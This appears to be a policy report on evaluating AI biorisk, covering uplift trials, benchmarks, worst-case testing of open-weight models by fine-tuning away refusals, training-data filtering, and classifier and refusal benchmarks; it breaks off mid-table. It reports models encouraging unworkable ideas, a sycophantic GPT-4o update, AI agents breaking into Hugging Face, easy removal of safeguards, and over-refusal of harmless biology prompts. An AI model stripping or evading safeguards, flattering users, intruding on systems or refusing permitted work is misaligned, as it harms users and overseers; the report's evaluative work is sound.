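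GPT-4 is long out of date, and Anthropic got much clearer results from newer models. Its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a hypothetical biological weapon. Some had basic internet resources, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans. People with the Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors.

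It's hard to know what "much higher" means for risk. Anthropic had defined its level of concern as a multiple of the internet group's score. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis by Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, points out that the internet group scored 25% in the Opus 4 trial. A fivefold increase would therefore mean a score of 125%. That could make sense if scores can exceed 100%, but Anthropic hadn't published the range of scores or the grading criteria.

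By 2026 Anthropic was also testing people with doctorates. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that experts with Claude Opus or an early version of Mythos worked much faster and wrote better protocols for complex virology experiments than those with only the internet, but every protocol contained critical errors that would have made it fail in a laboratory. Anthropic's evaluators also found that when an expert proposed an unworkable idea, the model often encouraged it.

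A model can therefore raise a plan's score a lot while barely changing its chance of success. For example, plans written with the model may score higher even though every plan, with or without it, would fail. Better plans could still matter, because a real attacker could try a plan, see it fail and correct it, whereas graders judge one version on paper. A plan with one fatal error is also probably easier to fix than a plan with five.

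### Novices on computer-based tasks

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom worked at SecureBio or the AI data company Scale AI, tested novices on eight sets of biology problems that needed no laboratory. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically each did one longer coding task, with or without AI. Those with AI could use several leading models from mid-2025 and compare their answers. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

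Access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a large increase that made it about three and a half times as high. The study's headline figure is that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, but this is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of being right (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one).

On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory work, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with AI, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% with the internet and 41.3% with AI, while experts without AI scored 31.0%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

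This doesn't mean that a novice with a chatbot is as good as a virologist. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and couldn't use AI, so the study doesn't show how an expert with AI would compare. All the written-test results come from only ten novices. Some participants had experience testing language models or writing prompts for them, so they may have been biology novices who weren't new to AI.

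Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI access gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. That figure is worrying, but some of these participants may have had difficulty without mentioning it.

### Novices at the bench

In 2024, Anthropic ran a small laboratory trial with eight people and fairly basic tasks, and saw no uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, which left little room for a model to help. Anthropic then joined other companies in sponsoring a larger laboratory trial, which was the most informative one.

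The Frontier Model Forum announced in *Latest from the FMF* that it and Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit, were funding a large laboratory study of whether AI helps novices. This appears to be the study Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, since both organisations funded that study and its design matches the announcement.

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models. Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The staff gave them goals but no protocols, and participants had to choose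 their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The tasks used low-risk materials and represented steps in building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless type that scientists use in gene therapy. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary from the non-profit that ran the trial, gives the share of each group that succeeded at each task.

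| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Keeping human cells alive and growing (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Joining pieces of DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring an amount of RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The researchers chose in advance to use completion of all three core tasks as their main measure. Five people completed all three with the internet and four with AI. Two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order, so this result is very weak evidence about whether AI helps or hinders.

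The trial was too small for tasks this hard. When planning it, Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters also predicted a clear benefit, with success rates of 12% and 27% for the two groups. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

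The same few people also seem to have done well at more than one task. If success at joining DNA had been unrelated to success at producing the virus, about 3% of the AI group and 2% of the internet group would have managed both. Larger shares than these completed all three core tasks. The main result therefore depended on a handful of able participants, and chance could easily have put one or two more of them in either group.

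After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices could do a task with the internet alone, about 28% could do it with AI, with a plausible range of 15% to 52%. A very large effect is unlikely, but a doubling is still possible.

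Other results point towards a modest benefit. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and grew cells successfully about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded at that task, against 62.5% of those without, a statistically significant difference. But the researchers didn't adjust for making several such comparisons, so one significant result isn't strong evidence by itself.

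### Why test scores don't carry over to the bench

According to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties from the Virology Capabilities Test. Novices in the bench trial that summer had access to o3 but gained little. What the test measures explains the apparent conflict between these results.

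SecureBio wrote the test to cover practical knowledge that is hard to find online. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Hindustan Times reports 322 questions, while *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 279, of which 172 need images. The Beam report describes the test as a measure of virology knowledge relevant to risk, not of the ability to misuse biology from start to finish.

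The low expert score, about 22%, is partly due to strict scoring. In the standard format, each question comes with several statements, and a person must pick out every true one and no false ones. Random guessing would succeed one time in 16 with four statements, and about one time in 1,000 with ten. An expert who judges three out of four statements correctly gets no credit, but might still do well in a laboratory, where they can try something, look at the result and ask a colleague.

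Novices using a model also score lower than the model does alone. By spring 2026, the latest models scored 55% to 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test without human help, about twice what novices had scored with older models. The study by Zhang and colleagues allows a fairer comparison. On a molecular biology test that involved no lab work, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while novices with AI scored 25.3%, about half as much.

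Hong and colleagues suggest that one reason is that experts write the benchmark questions in precise technical language, having already identified the details that matter. A novice looking at a failed experiment may not know which details to mention, what to ask next, or whether the answer makes sense. In the bench trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model. Using the models more didn't predict success, so low usage probably wasn't the only problem.

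Tacit skill is the most familiar explanation for the gap. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera writes that even moving liquid with a pipette depends on the angle, the speed and the feel of the material, and that students sometimes need more than 50 attempts. A chatbot can't help much with learning this. Participants in both groups of the bench trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense if they needed to see someone doing the work.

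Tacit skill doesn't explain the pattern of results very well, though. Growing cells was expected to be difficult because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. But more than half of the internet group managed it, and AI seems to have helped most with this task. AI didn't help people complete the DNA task, which depends more on choosing the right fragments and chemicals, something a language model ought to be good at.

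Hong and colleagues found that the models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI sent in their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models often gave quick answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". SecureBio and RAND, a research institute, later analysed the participants' transcripts. According to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, they also found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so tacit knowledge was not the only barrier.

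The result will hold longer if the main obstacle is hands-on skill, which better language models won't remove quickly, than if it is wrong answers, which each new model could reduce. The trial used models from mid-2025, and GPT-5 only became available to participants on day 28 of 39. Torres thinks newer models are less likely to invent plausible but false sequences. His group planned to publish a follow-up trial later in 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by November.

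The gap between the bench and computer results may also be smaller than "no significant uplift" and "4.16 times more accurate" suggest. In comparable terms, the estimated uplift is 1.4-fold at the bench, though it could be as high as 2.6-fold, and about 3.5-fold on a computer. There is probably still a real difference, but some of the contrast comes from the small number of successes in the bench study and the use of an odds ratio in the computer study.

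### Should developers wait for laboratory proof?

Epoch AI criticized biological benchmarks in 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards. It found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Most of the public benchmarks had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum to be told apart. Epoch AI considered the Virology Capabilities Test the most informative benchmark in common use, and it hadn't saturated at the time. But models had outscored human experts on it, and no one knew what this implied for a real attack.

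A low score from a well-run benchmark is fairly reassuring, but a high one is ambiguous, because the test leaves out manual skill, access to a laboratory and the need to repeat experiments until they work. Some sceptics think these barriers matter most. Epoch AI concluded that the evaluations of the time didn't provide strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons.

Epoch AI largely agreed with Anthropic's decision to add safeguards, since the tests couldn't rule out the danger. It also conceded that requiring physical proof may be too strict a standard, because laboratory trials are expensive and hard to repeat for every model. For example, four new frontier models with better biological capabilities came out in the six months it took to publish the trial by Hong and colleagues, according to Hindustan Times.

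An organiser of that trial makes the same point in *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, an essay that GovAI and METR both published. Rigorous trials don't fit commercial release schedules, so the organiser proposes running them separately, ideally every six months, to check whether the benchmarks are meaningful. In the organiser's view, the main constraint is finding people who can run such trials, and money matters less. The organiser also argues that companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows that they urgently need them.

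This seems right, mostly because adding safeguards too late is much worse than adding them too early. Adding them too early inconveniences some scientists and may slow useful research. But if a developer waits for a trial to show large uplift, the result will arrive months after the model's release, and if anyone can download the weights, it will be too late to add safeguards. Still, the argument only supports precautions whose burden is small compared with the danger, so a high but ambiguous test score doesn't justify every possible restriction.

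Laboratory trials wouldn't end the disagreement anyway. They can overstate uplift by giving participants equipment that an attacker would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues' trial, for example, left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory. Trials can also understate uplift, since a determined attacker could spend longer than the eight weeks Hong and colleagues allowed. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would associate a fivefold uplift in a future version of the trial with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

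### Which deployment settings the trials represent

In most of these studies, each participant worked alone with a chat assistant. The studies had different safeguards turned on, so they resemble different deployment settings.

| Study | People | AI system | Closest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students | GPT-4 without browsing; no refusals for the experts | Trusted access for the experts, a public app for the students |
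| Anthropic's planning trials | People standing in for non-expert attackers | Claude with safeguards removed | Stolen weights, or a service whose safeguards have failed |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 biology novices, some experienced with AI | Several chat models with safeguards, plus a browsing tool | Public apps |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices in a laboratory | Several chat models with safety classifiers off | A public app whose classifiers have failed |

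The bench result doesn't show how much the public versions of these models would help, because classifiers might have blocked some of the help that participants got. It also isn't a worst case for downloadable models, because someone with the weights could adapt the model to biology and connect it to other software. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst-case risk.

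AI agents hardly feature in these trials. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, some people used chat models to help with coding tasks, and the average score on one task rose from 16.7% to 77.8%, but a person still decided what to do at each step. An agent that searches, runs code and checks its own work might avoid some of the losses that occur when a novice has to ask the questions. It might also carry an early mistake through many later steps. None of the trials tested a language model together with specialised design tools or robotic experiments.

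Trained teams are the other large gap in the evidence. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, told Hindustan Times that people with advanced biology degrees might have a better chance of benefiting than novices. They can describe a problem properly and are more likely to notice a bad answer. The GovAI essay calls on researchers to start piloting trials of expert uplift now, and predicts that trials for many critical threats will be much harder to run.

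Internet access alone would also be a poor baseline for such a team, because its members already have colleagues to consult, professional software and years of practice. The comparison should be with a similar team using everything it normally would except the model under test.

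## What should be tested before anyone can download a model?

Participants in the trials above mostly used chat models as the developers had built them. Someone who downloads a model's weights can train the model further, connect it to any software and disable its safeguards, probably without the developer ever finding out. Before publishing weights, a developer should test the model with the kinds of changes a capable adversary could make, because testing only the released version could miss much of the danger.

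### What a developer gives up

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that open-weight models are hard to manage because nobody can monitor them centrally or recall them after release, and users can modify them freely.

According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic banned and reported accounts after people used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The company could do this partly because Claude runs on a closed system that it monitors. If the same people had run an open-weight model on their own computers, nobody would have seen their requests.

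A safety classifier published alongside an open-weight model only works for users who choose to keep it. Refusals trained into the weights are harder to remove, but further training can undo them. Casper and colleagues report that people have already modified thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

A skilled team can strip a model's safeguards once and republish the result for anyone to download, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. (Concordia AI wrote the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models.) Evaluators therefore can't leave novices out of the threat model just because novices don't know how to retrain a model. The largest models do need a lot of computing power to run, which keeps some people from using them unless somebody else hosts them.

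The other problem is that a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of its hosted models, after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI couldn't have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading over 3 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

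In the formula above, safeguards on an open release fail in 100% of attempts. A developer therefore learns almost nothing about deliberate misuse from testing refusals. The risk of such misuse depends almost entirely on how much the model would help without safeguards.

Capability thresholds also work differently for open-weight models. When a hosted model reaches one, the developer adds stronger safeguards. The developer can't apply most of those safeguards to an open-weight model, so the main option left is to withhold it or delay its release. Tse and colleagues want developers to set lower thresholds for open models than for hosted ones, whereas OpenAI judged gpt-oss against the same High threshold that it uses for its hosted models. A lower threshold seems right if tests tend to underestimate what attackers can do, because a developer can correct that mistake on a hosted service but not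 after publishing the weights.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and a smaller one, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make the larger model as capable as possible in biology, and tested that version. Developers of open-weight models had usually estimated harm by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests. The researchers thought this was a mistake because a determined attacker would modify the model.

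According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to know whether an adversary could train the model up to High capability and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, the ability to collect relevant data, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot of extra training on an existing one. To simulate the attack, the team used OpenAI's own training tools to train the model to stop refusing, do better at biology tasks, and use a web browser well. OpenAI hasn't released the resulting version.

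They compared it with a helpful-only version of o3, which OpenAI had placed below High. They also compared it with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, all from Chinese developers.

| Test | Adapted gpt-oss against o3 | Adapted gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, multiple choice | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
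| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long written answers on the stages of an attack | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting experts' unpublished protocols | Worse | Significantly better |
| Four SecureBio tests, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing |

OpenAI's internal safety advisers reviewed the work and concluded that even the adapted model didn't reach High capability. OpenAI also found that, on most of the tests, at least one existing open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Both findings contributed to its decision to release the weights.

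The test with long written answers shows why the adaptation was worth doing. The released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the adapted version beat the human expert baseline of about 20%.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding a browsing tool. Testers with a smaller budget may therefore get much of the gain from these two changes, at least for a model that has had as much general training as gpt-oss. Having the model answer a question many times and taking its most common answer didn't help. The adapted model was still worse than experts at finding errors in protocols, even though the researchers had built training data specifically for this task.

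### How much the gpt-oss result can establish

The finding that gpt-oss stayed below High depends heavily on the comparison with o3. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had decided to treat ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution. The comparison used o3 rather than ChatGPT agent, even though ChatGPT agent and the adapted gpt-oss could both browse the web. A model that roughly matches o3 on SecureBio's tests may not be far below the High threshold, particularly as nobody knows exactly where that threshold is.

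Experts supplied baseline scores for some of the tests, but nobody attempted a task with the model's help, so the study didn't measure uplift. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for steps where an attacker might get stuck, and the bench trial suggests that scores on such tests predict performance in the laboratory rather poorly. This is mildly reassuring for a release decision, since the adapted model would probably help a novice less than its scores suggest.

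Other limits may have led the tests to understate the risk. Wallace and colleagues had fairly small sets of training data, gave the model only basic tools, and didn't try putting back the hazardous text that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. An attacker who did any of these things better might get more out of the model. OpenAI also tested gpt-oss with the software of summer 2025, but people will be able to run the same weights in 2028 with whatever tools exist by then. No test before release can cover those future tools, which is another reason to leave a margin below the threshold.

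The comparison with other open models was also uneven, because OpenAI adapted its own model but not its rivals'. The rivals' worst-case scores would probably have been higher if they had been adapted too, so the comparison makes gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was. Wallace and colleagues accept this bias because it strengthens the conclusion that a rival is at least as capable as gpt-oss on a test when it matches gpt-oss without being adapted. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio's part of the work, which shows that a developer's list of rival models can be out of date before testing is finished.

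### What later releases have changed

Wallace and colleagues warned in 2025 that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. Open models have since become much stronger. According to CBS News, Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, says its model trails the best from Anthropic and OpenAI but beats some closed frontier models in certain categories, including rebuilding software projects, which isn't evidence about biology.

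A later study at RAND does concern biology. Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, tested several open-weight models with her team. She describes their capabilities as "quite comparable" to those of frontier models, and removing their safeguards as "pretty trivial and low-cost". She thinks many capable actors could obtain a strong open model and remove its safeguards.

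"Quite comparable" is imprecise, and a small gap could matter if it falls at a step where attackers get stuck. Guerra also stresses that getting information out of a model is only one small step towards an attack, and that the risk across the whole path is very hard to test. But her two findings matter more together than separately. Easily removed safeguards are tolerable on a weak model, but her team found them on strong models, which are easier to manage when their safeguards hold.

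Each stronger model needs its own worst-case test before anyone can download it, because the gpt-oss result covers only that model.

Most developers don't seem to be doing suitable tests. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing evaluations are mostly designed for closed models and overlook the particular risks of open ones. They propose four "proportional evaluation" approaches (PE1 to PE4) and check how developers tested the models released from the start of 2025 to April 2026. Only one of the 37 model families met all four, and most met none.

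For most open releases, then, the public has little evidence about the version an attacker would use. Most of the 37 aren't necessarily dangerous, since a weak model can do little harm even without elaborate testing, and a developer that used none of the four approaches could still have run ordinary benchmarks. Stephen Casper co-wrote the paper and also led the work on open technical problems cited above, so the two criticisms aren't fully independent.

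Tse and colleagues make similar but more detailed recommendations. They consider it necessary to test how a model behaves after hostile retraining before an open release, and want auditors to have full access to the weights. They also want developers to estimate the "safety gap", the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. This gap tends to widen as models get larger. Testing should be most intensive for an open model more capable than the best closed models, and much lighter for one well below that level.

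Z.AI took a more cautious approach with GLM-5.3, releasing it in stages and citing dual-use risks. The company first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access, including through an API. It published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This account comes from a document that Z.AI co-wrote, which doesn't give results for biology. Still, hosting a model first gives the developer some time to watch how people use it and reconsider releasing the weights, a decision it can't reverse once they are public.

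Government testing may not fill the gap, at least in the United States. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, writes that the federal government's voluntary safety review apparently excludes open-weight models. Little is public about the programme, so this could be wrong or could change.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

If users can remove a safeguard, a developer might do better to keep the model from learning the dangerous material at all. Most of a language model's knowledge comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from an enormous collection of text. Developers usually add safeguards after this stage, when the knowledge is already in the weights.

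O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered the training text instead. They used a list of keywords to flag documents that might contain biology relevant to weapons, which left more than 90% of documents unflagged. In one version, they deleted every flagged document. In another, they used a small classifier during the last part of training to identify and keep flagged documents that were harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

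The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on filtered and unfiltered text. They tested the models' knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to threats but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original questions, compared with 25% for random guessing, so O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The models trained on filtered text did no better than chance on that version, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

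The researchers next tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models whose safeguards were added after pretraining. Retraining for harmless purposes also didn't restore the missing knowledge, although it quickly weakened some of the other safeguards.

This is the most promising result so far for open-weight safeguards, but the models were small and each attack used only about 17 hours on two high-end chips. For gpt-oss, OpenAI imagined an attacker with a budget of at least a million dollars. The test also measured knowledge of facts, which is only part of what an attacker would want from a model. Troubleshooting a failed experiment may depend more on general reasoning and ordinary biology, and no filter can remove those without making the model useless to biologists.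 Casper and colleagues acknowledge that even this filter removed many harmless documents.

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company filtered hazardous biological material from the training data and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. To see what difference the halving made, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way. They expected o4-mini to do better at biology, but it didn't.

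The two results may be compatible. OpenAI halved the biology text, which still leaves a model plenty to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove a whole topic. But OpenAI also tested different skills on a much larger model, so it's hard to tell which difference mattered. Casper and colleagues suspect that success depends on the details of the filtering, and complain that developers seldom publish how much data they remove.

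Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it later. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well. A browsing tool could supply such passages automatically. They also combined filtering with a second safeguard that made models worse at using dangerous text, which helped, but nothing they tried withstood further training and supplied text together.

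A developer who relies on filtering should test the model with browsing on and relevant documents supplied, because the score would otherwise be misleadingly low. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a search tool can find the dangerous information, a person could use the tool directly, so the model probably adds little. That argument is only partly convincing, because the novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues all had the internet and still did much better with AI. Some of the gain may have come from knowledge that a filter would have removed, but some probably came from explaining and combining what was already online.

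### Does a new release matter if equal models already exist?

Withholding weights prevents valuable work. Scientists can run an open model on their own computers, which matters for patient records and other data they can't send elsewhere. Developers can adapt it to languages and specialisms that large companies neglect. Safety researchers can retrain it and study its internal workings, which outsiders can rarely do with a closed model. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered models to support this kind of research.

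Open models can also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models, but their safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attack and blocked it. According to CBS News, the company used open-weight models instead. In July more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They accepted that the risks are "real and distinct", but argued that open models widen access and help people find and fix weaknesses. Their main examples come from cybersecurity, and it's less clear that defenders against biological attacks would gain as much.

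Given these benefits, it would be a pity to hold back a model that wouldn't make an attack any likelier. This is where the marginal-risk argument comes in. It goes roughly like this:

1. The harm from a release is the difference between the world with it and the world without it.
2. Attackers can already download a model that is about as capable.
3. So the new release adds very little risk, and its benefits may easily outweigh that.

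The first premise is hard to dispute. The second depends on which existing model is used for comparison. That model must be as useful as the new one after an attacker adapts it, and about as easy to run. Wallace and colleagues mention that two models with the same scores could differ in how often they make things up or how easily someone can train them. Attackers must also be able to get the existing model. This makes a hosted model a poor comparison, since its provider can block requests and close accounts. Another open model is a good comparison because nobody can withdraw it.

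But the conclusion applies to one release at a time, and small increases add up. Suppose the best open model scores 40 on some test, and experts agree that 60 would be dangerous. Five developers in turn each publish a model that scores 4 points higher than the last. Each can truthfully say that its release barely advanced the frontier, yet the fifth model scores 60. Test noise makes this worse, because the margins of error on some of OpenAI's evaluations were several points wide, and a developer might honestly report no difference when there was one.

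Companies could in principle reverse such a drift in hosted models by restricting the latest versions, but the capability of the best open model never goes down. As the number of open models grows, a developer can more easily show that the next one adds little, even as the chance grows that an attacker could raise its capability to High.

Wallace and colleagues saw this problem and advised developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk. Tse and colleagues want developers to review periodically whether the accumulated change calls for a different threshold. A developer could first check whether the adapted model crosses a fixed limit, and compare it with existing models only if it doesn't. Under this rule, the fifth developer in the example would have to stop, however small its own step was.

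If somebody ignores the fixed limit and publishes a model that scores 60, a sixth developer who withholds an equally capable model adds little safety and denies the public its benefits. The marginal-risk argument is strongest in this case. It would still be worth checking whether the sixth model is cheaper to run or more reliable, since either could bring in attackers whom the fifth didn't help. The limit is therefore most useful before anyone has crossed it, and it works only if developers in different countries keep to it.

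The right limit also depends on what would stop an attacker who has a capable model. RAND (2026) proposes nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks, only some of which concern the models. Others include screening customers who order biological materials, detecting outbreaks early and tracing who was responsible. With these in place, society could tolerate a more capable open model. However, RAND expects some of the measures to take years to build, so a developer publishing weights now has to judge the release against existing defences.

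## What should be tested when the public uses a model through a company's service?

A company that hosts a model keeps the weights, so users can't simply switch its safeguards off. This makes it worthwhile to test refusals, which is nearly pointless for a model that users can download. The developer needs to measure both what help the model could give without safeguards and how much of that help a persistent user can still get with them on.

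AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* explains why the second measurement now matters so much. A company can show that its model lacks dangerous abilities or that it is safe despite having them. By August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities, so their case for public release depended on safeguards.

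Tests of the unsafeguarded model and the public version should use the same questions and grading. If the unsafeguarded model scores 80 and determined testers can only get the public version to score 20, the safeguards greatly limit what they can get from the model. If the testers can get it to score 75, the safeguards mostly slow them down.

### The layers between a user and an answer

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) groups safeguards by whether they limit what a model knows, shape how it behaves, detect and interrupt misuse, control access, or support defences outside the company. All the Forum's member firms include refusal training and automated monitoring of requests and answers in their safety policies. A public service usually has four layers to test.

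Refusal training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. To test it, evaluators turn off the other safeguards, send the model both dangerous and harmless requests, and repeat each request several times because answers vary. A provider that lets customers retrain a hosted model through its API should also test the retrained versions, because further training can undo refusals.

A developer also needs to know how many dangerous exchanges its safety classifiers miss, how many harmless ones they stop, and how well they hold up against skilled people trying to get past them. A standard list of prompts can measure the first two, but the third requires red-teaming.

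Account monitoring looks for patterns over time. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts, which an instant check of each exchange won't reveal. Evaluators can test monitoring by having red-teamers work from ordinary-looking accounts, then counting how many the system flags and how soon. In 2025, Anthropic said it would do something similar by running its monitoring on people in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who find ways past the safeguards.

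Enforcement is what the company does after it finds a problem, such as closing an account or repairing a classifier. The evidence here is mostly about how long the company takes to act and how many banned users come back.

Developers also have to test the layers together. Suppose two layers each miss 10% of dangerous requests. If their failures are independent, only 1% get past both, but if both miss the same requests, 10% do. Layers can also interfere with each other. The Forum points out that outright refusals may push attackers to vary their approach, which makes their misuse harder to detect.

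### Why most blocked users are innocent

A false negative is a dangerous request that a classifier lets through, and a false positive is a legitimate request that it blocks. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that the classifier blocks.

Even a low false-positive rate can produce a lot of mistakes when misuse is rare. Suppose a service receives a million biology requests, of which 100 are attempts at misuse, and its classifier catches 95% of those. (All these numbers are invented.)

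| False-positive rate | Misuse blocked | Legitimate requests blocked | Share of blocks that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 99% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 91% |

This classifier may still be useful. Blocking 10,000 harmless requests might be acceptable if it stops 95 dangerous ones, particularly if the blocked users can rephrase or get an answer elsewhere. But if a company banned everyone its classifier flagged, almost all of the people it banned would be innocent. Enforcement needs more evidence than a single flag, which is another reason to keep records over time.

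The table also shows why a developer has to measure false negatives separately. If the classifier in the first row got worse and caught only 45 of the 100 dangerous requests, the total number of blocks would fall from 10,094 to 10,044, a change too small for anyone watching the total to notice.

### What BioTIER measures

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, measured both kinds of error in 52 models from ten developers. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 prompts, and each prompt had to pass three rounds of expert review. They fall into three sets:

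- 249 prompts ask for knowledge that could contribute to a catastrophe. The researchers think models should refuse these for all general users.
- 149 ask about dual-use research, which models should refuse for the public and could answer for vetted scientists.
- 144 ask about harmless biology, and models should always answer. Ten of the 24 themes in this set lie deliberately close to the line, such as general questions about biosafety.

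The researchers gave each model every prompt ten times, without tools or follow-up questions. If the provider's system signalled a refusal, they counted the reply as a refusal. Otherwise, three smaller models voted on whether the reply contained the specific substance requested. An answer with warnings still counted as an answer, and a vague substitute counted as a refusal.

The models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the hazardous prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the most, but it answered only 76.3% of the harmless prompts, the lowest share of any model, while most models answered over 98%. The best open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, refused 47.1% of the hazardous prompts.

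Sonnet 4.6's false-positive rate could be much lower in real use than the 24% measured on the benchmark. Its wrongful refusals clustered in borderline themes, which are probably far more common in the benchmark than in ordinary traffic.

Developers should also look at results by topic, because a model can refuse 95% of hazardous prompts overall while offering little protection on one topic. Among the four most cautious models, a single topic made up 42% to 45% of the hazardous prompts they wrongly answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that topic, which Marshall and colleagues left unnamed for safety reasons.

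In July the researchers tested four of the models again, a few weeks after the first run.

| Model | Hazardous prompts refused, May | Hazardous prompts refused, July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
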